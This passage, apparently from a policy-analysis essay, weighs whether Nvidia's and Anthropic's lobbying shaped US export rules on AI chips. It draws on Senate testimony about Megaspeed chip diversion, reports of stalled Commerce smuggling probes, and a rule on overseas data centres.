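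In his Senate statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. He also said that he never gave the former executive confidential information and did not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. His denials about chip sales and diversion concern what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if the criminal investigation finds that Megaspeed diverted chips. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* reports a Republican chairman's view that Teter's account conflicted with Huang's, but that view does not establish whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

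According to Hendrix's transcript of the December 3 hearing, Tim Scott asked whether companies could hold such technology "without perpetual oversight" and demanded that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about chip sales. After two years of trying to change the rules, Nvidia was now reorganising itself to satisfy the people who wrote them, and Huang announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

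In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, sources inside the Commerce Department said that the department's leaders had obstructed investigations of smuggled Nvidia chips. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce". Investigators turned to the FBI instead, according to the sources.

If this is true, it could meet Carpenter and Moss's standard more easily than any of the licensing decisions. The public interest is easy to define here because Nvidia, Anthropic and Congress all agree that the government should catch smugglers. Dropping sound cases would clearly move policy away from that interest. But the sources' claims about the department's leaders don't establish that Nvidia asked them to hold back or knew that they had, and officials may drop a case because it is weak or to avoid embarrassment. The commerce secretary is due to testify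 about Nvidia on December 17.

According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on data centres abroad, a job that BIS normally does itself. The reason may have been that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to deal with Nvidia. A simpler explanation is that the Treasury took charge because the rule affected trade talks with China.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this rule, which gave it much of what it had asked for. Amodei called for a crackdown on remote access in September, and the rule appeared two months later. In its second-quarter report, Anthropic listed the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury among the offices it had lobbied. If a commercial interest, contact with the right officials and a favourable decision soon afterwards are enough to show that Nvidia captured the H200 decision, they are also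 enough to show that Anthropic captured this rule.

Yet few people would conclude from this that Anthropic wrote the rule. It had spent much of the year in open conflict with the administration, and its report lists the Treasury alongside more than a dozen subjects, only some of them about chips. Senators, think tanks and former officials had asked for similar limits, and the Megaspeed affair had just made renting chips to Chinese companies look dangerous. American cloud companies also benefited from the rule's exemptions. These are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's influence on the rule, and most have a counterpart in the case against Nvidia.

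### How far company influence reached

Nvidia did best when it asked for things that already suited Trump. He liked undoing Biden's rules, making deals with foreign leaders and collecting money for the Treasury, and Nvidia's requests let him do all three. It lost when several senior officials disagreed with what it wanted, as they did over Blackwell. Within these limits, Nvidia probably affected which chip Washington offered, when, and on what terms. Those differences can be worth billions of dollars.

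Anthropic's record is even weaker evidence that lobbying decides the rules. The Washington Examiner attributes Anthropic's "legislative victories" partly to an expensive team of lobbyists from both parties. On chips, though, Anthropic lost over the Diffusion Rule, the H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200. It spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in each of the first two quarters of 2026, while H200 licences stayed in force. It then got a rule it liked when the other side was caught up in a scandal.

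Nvidia's influence also depended on a few people. The company had not changed the law or built broad support in Congress, where both parties remained hostile to selling advanced chips to China. An arrangement between a chief executive and a president can produce a decision in five days, but it can fail just as quickly if either becomes a liability to the other. A day after BIS released the new rule, Nvidia stopped the H200 sales it had spent much of 2025 trying to win.
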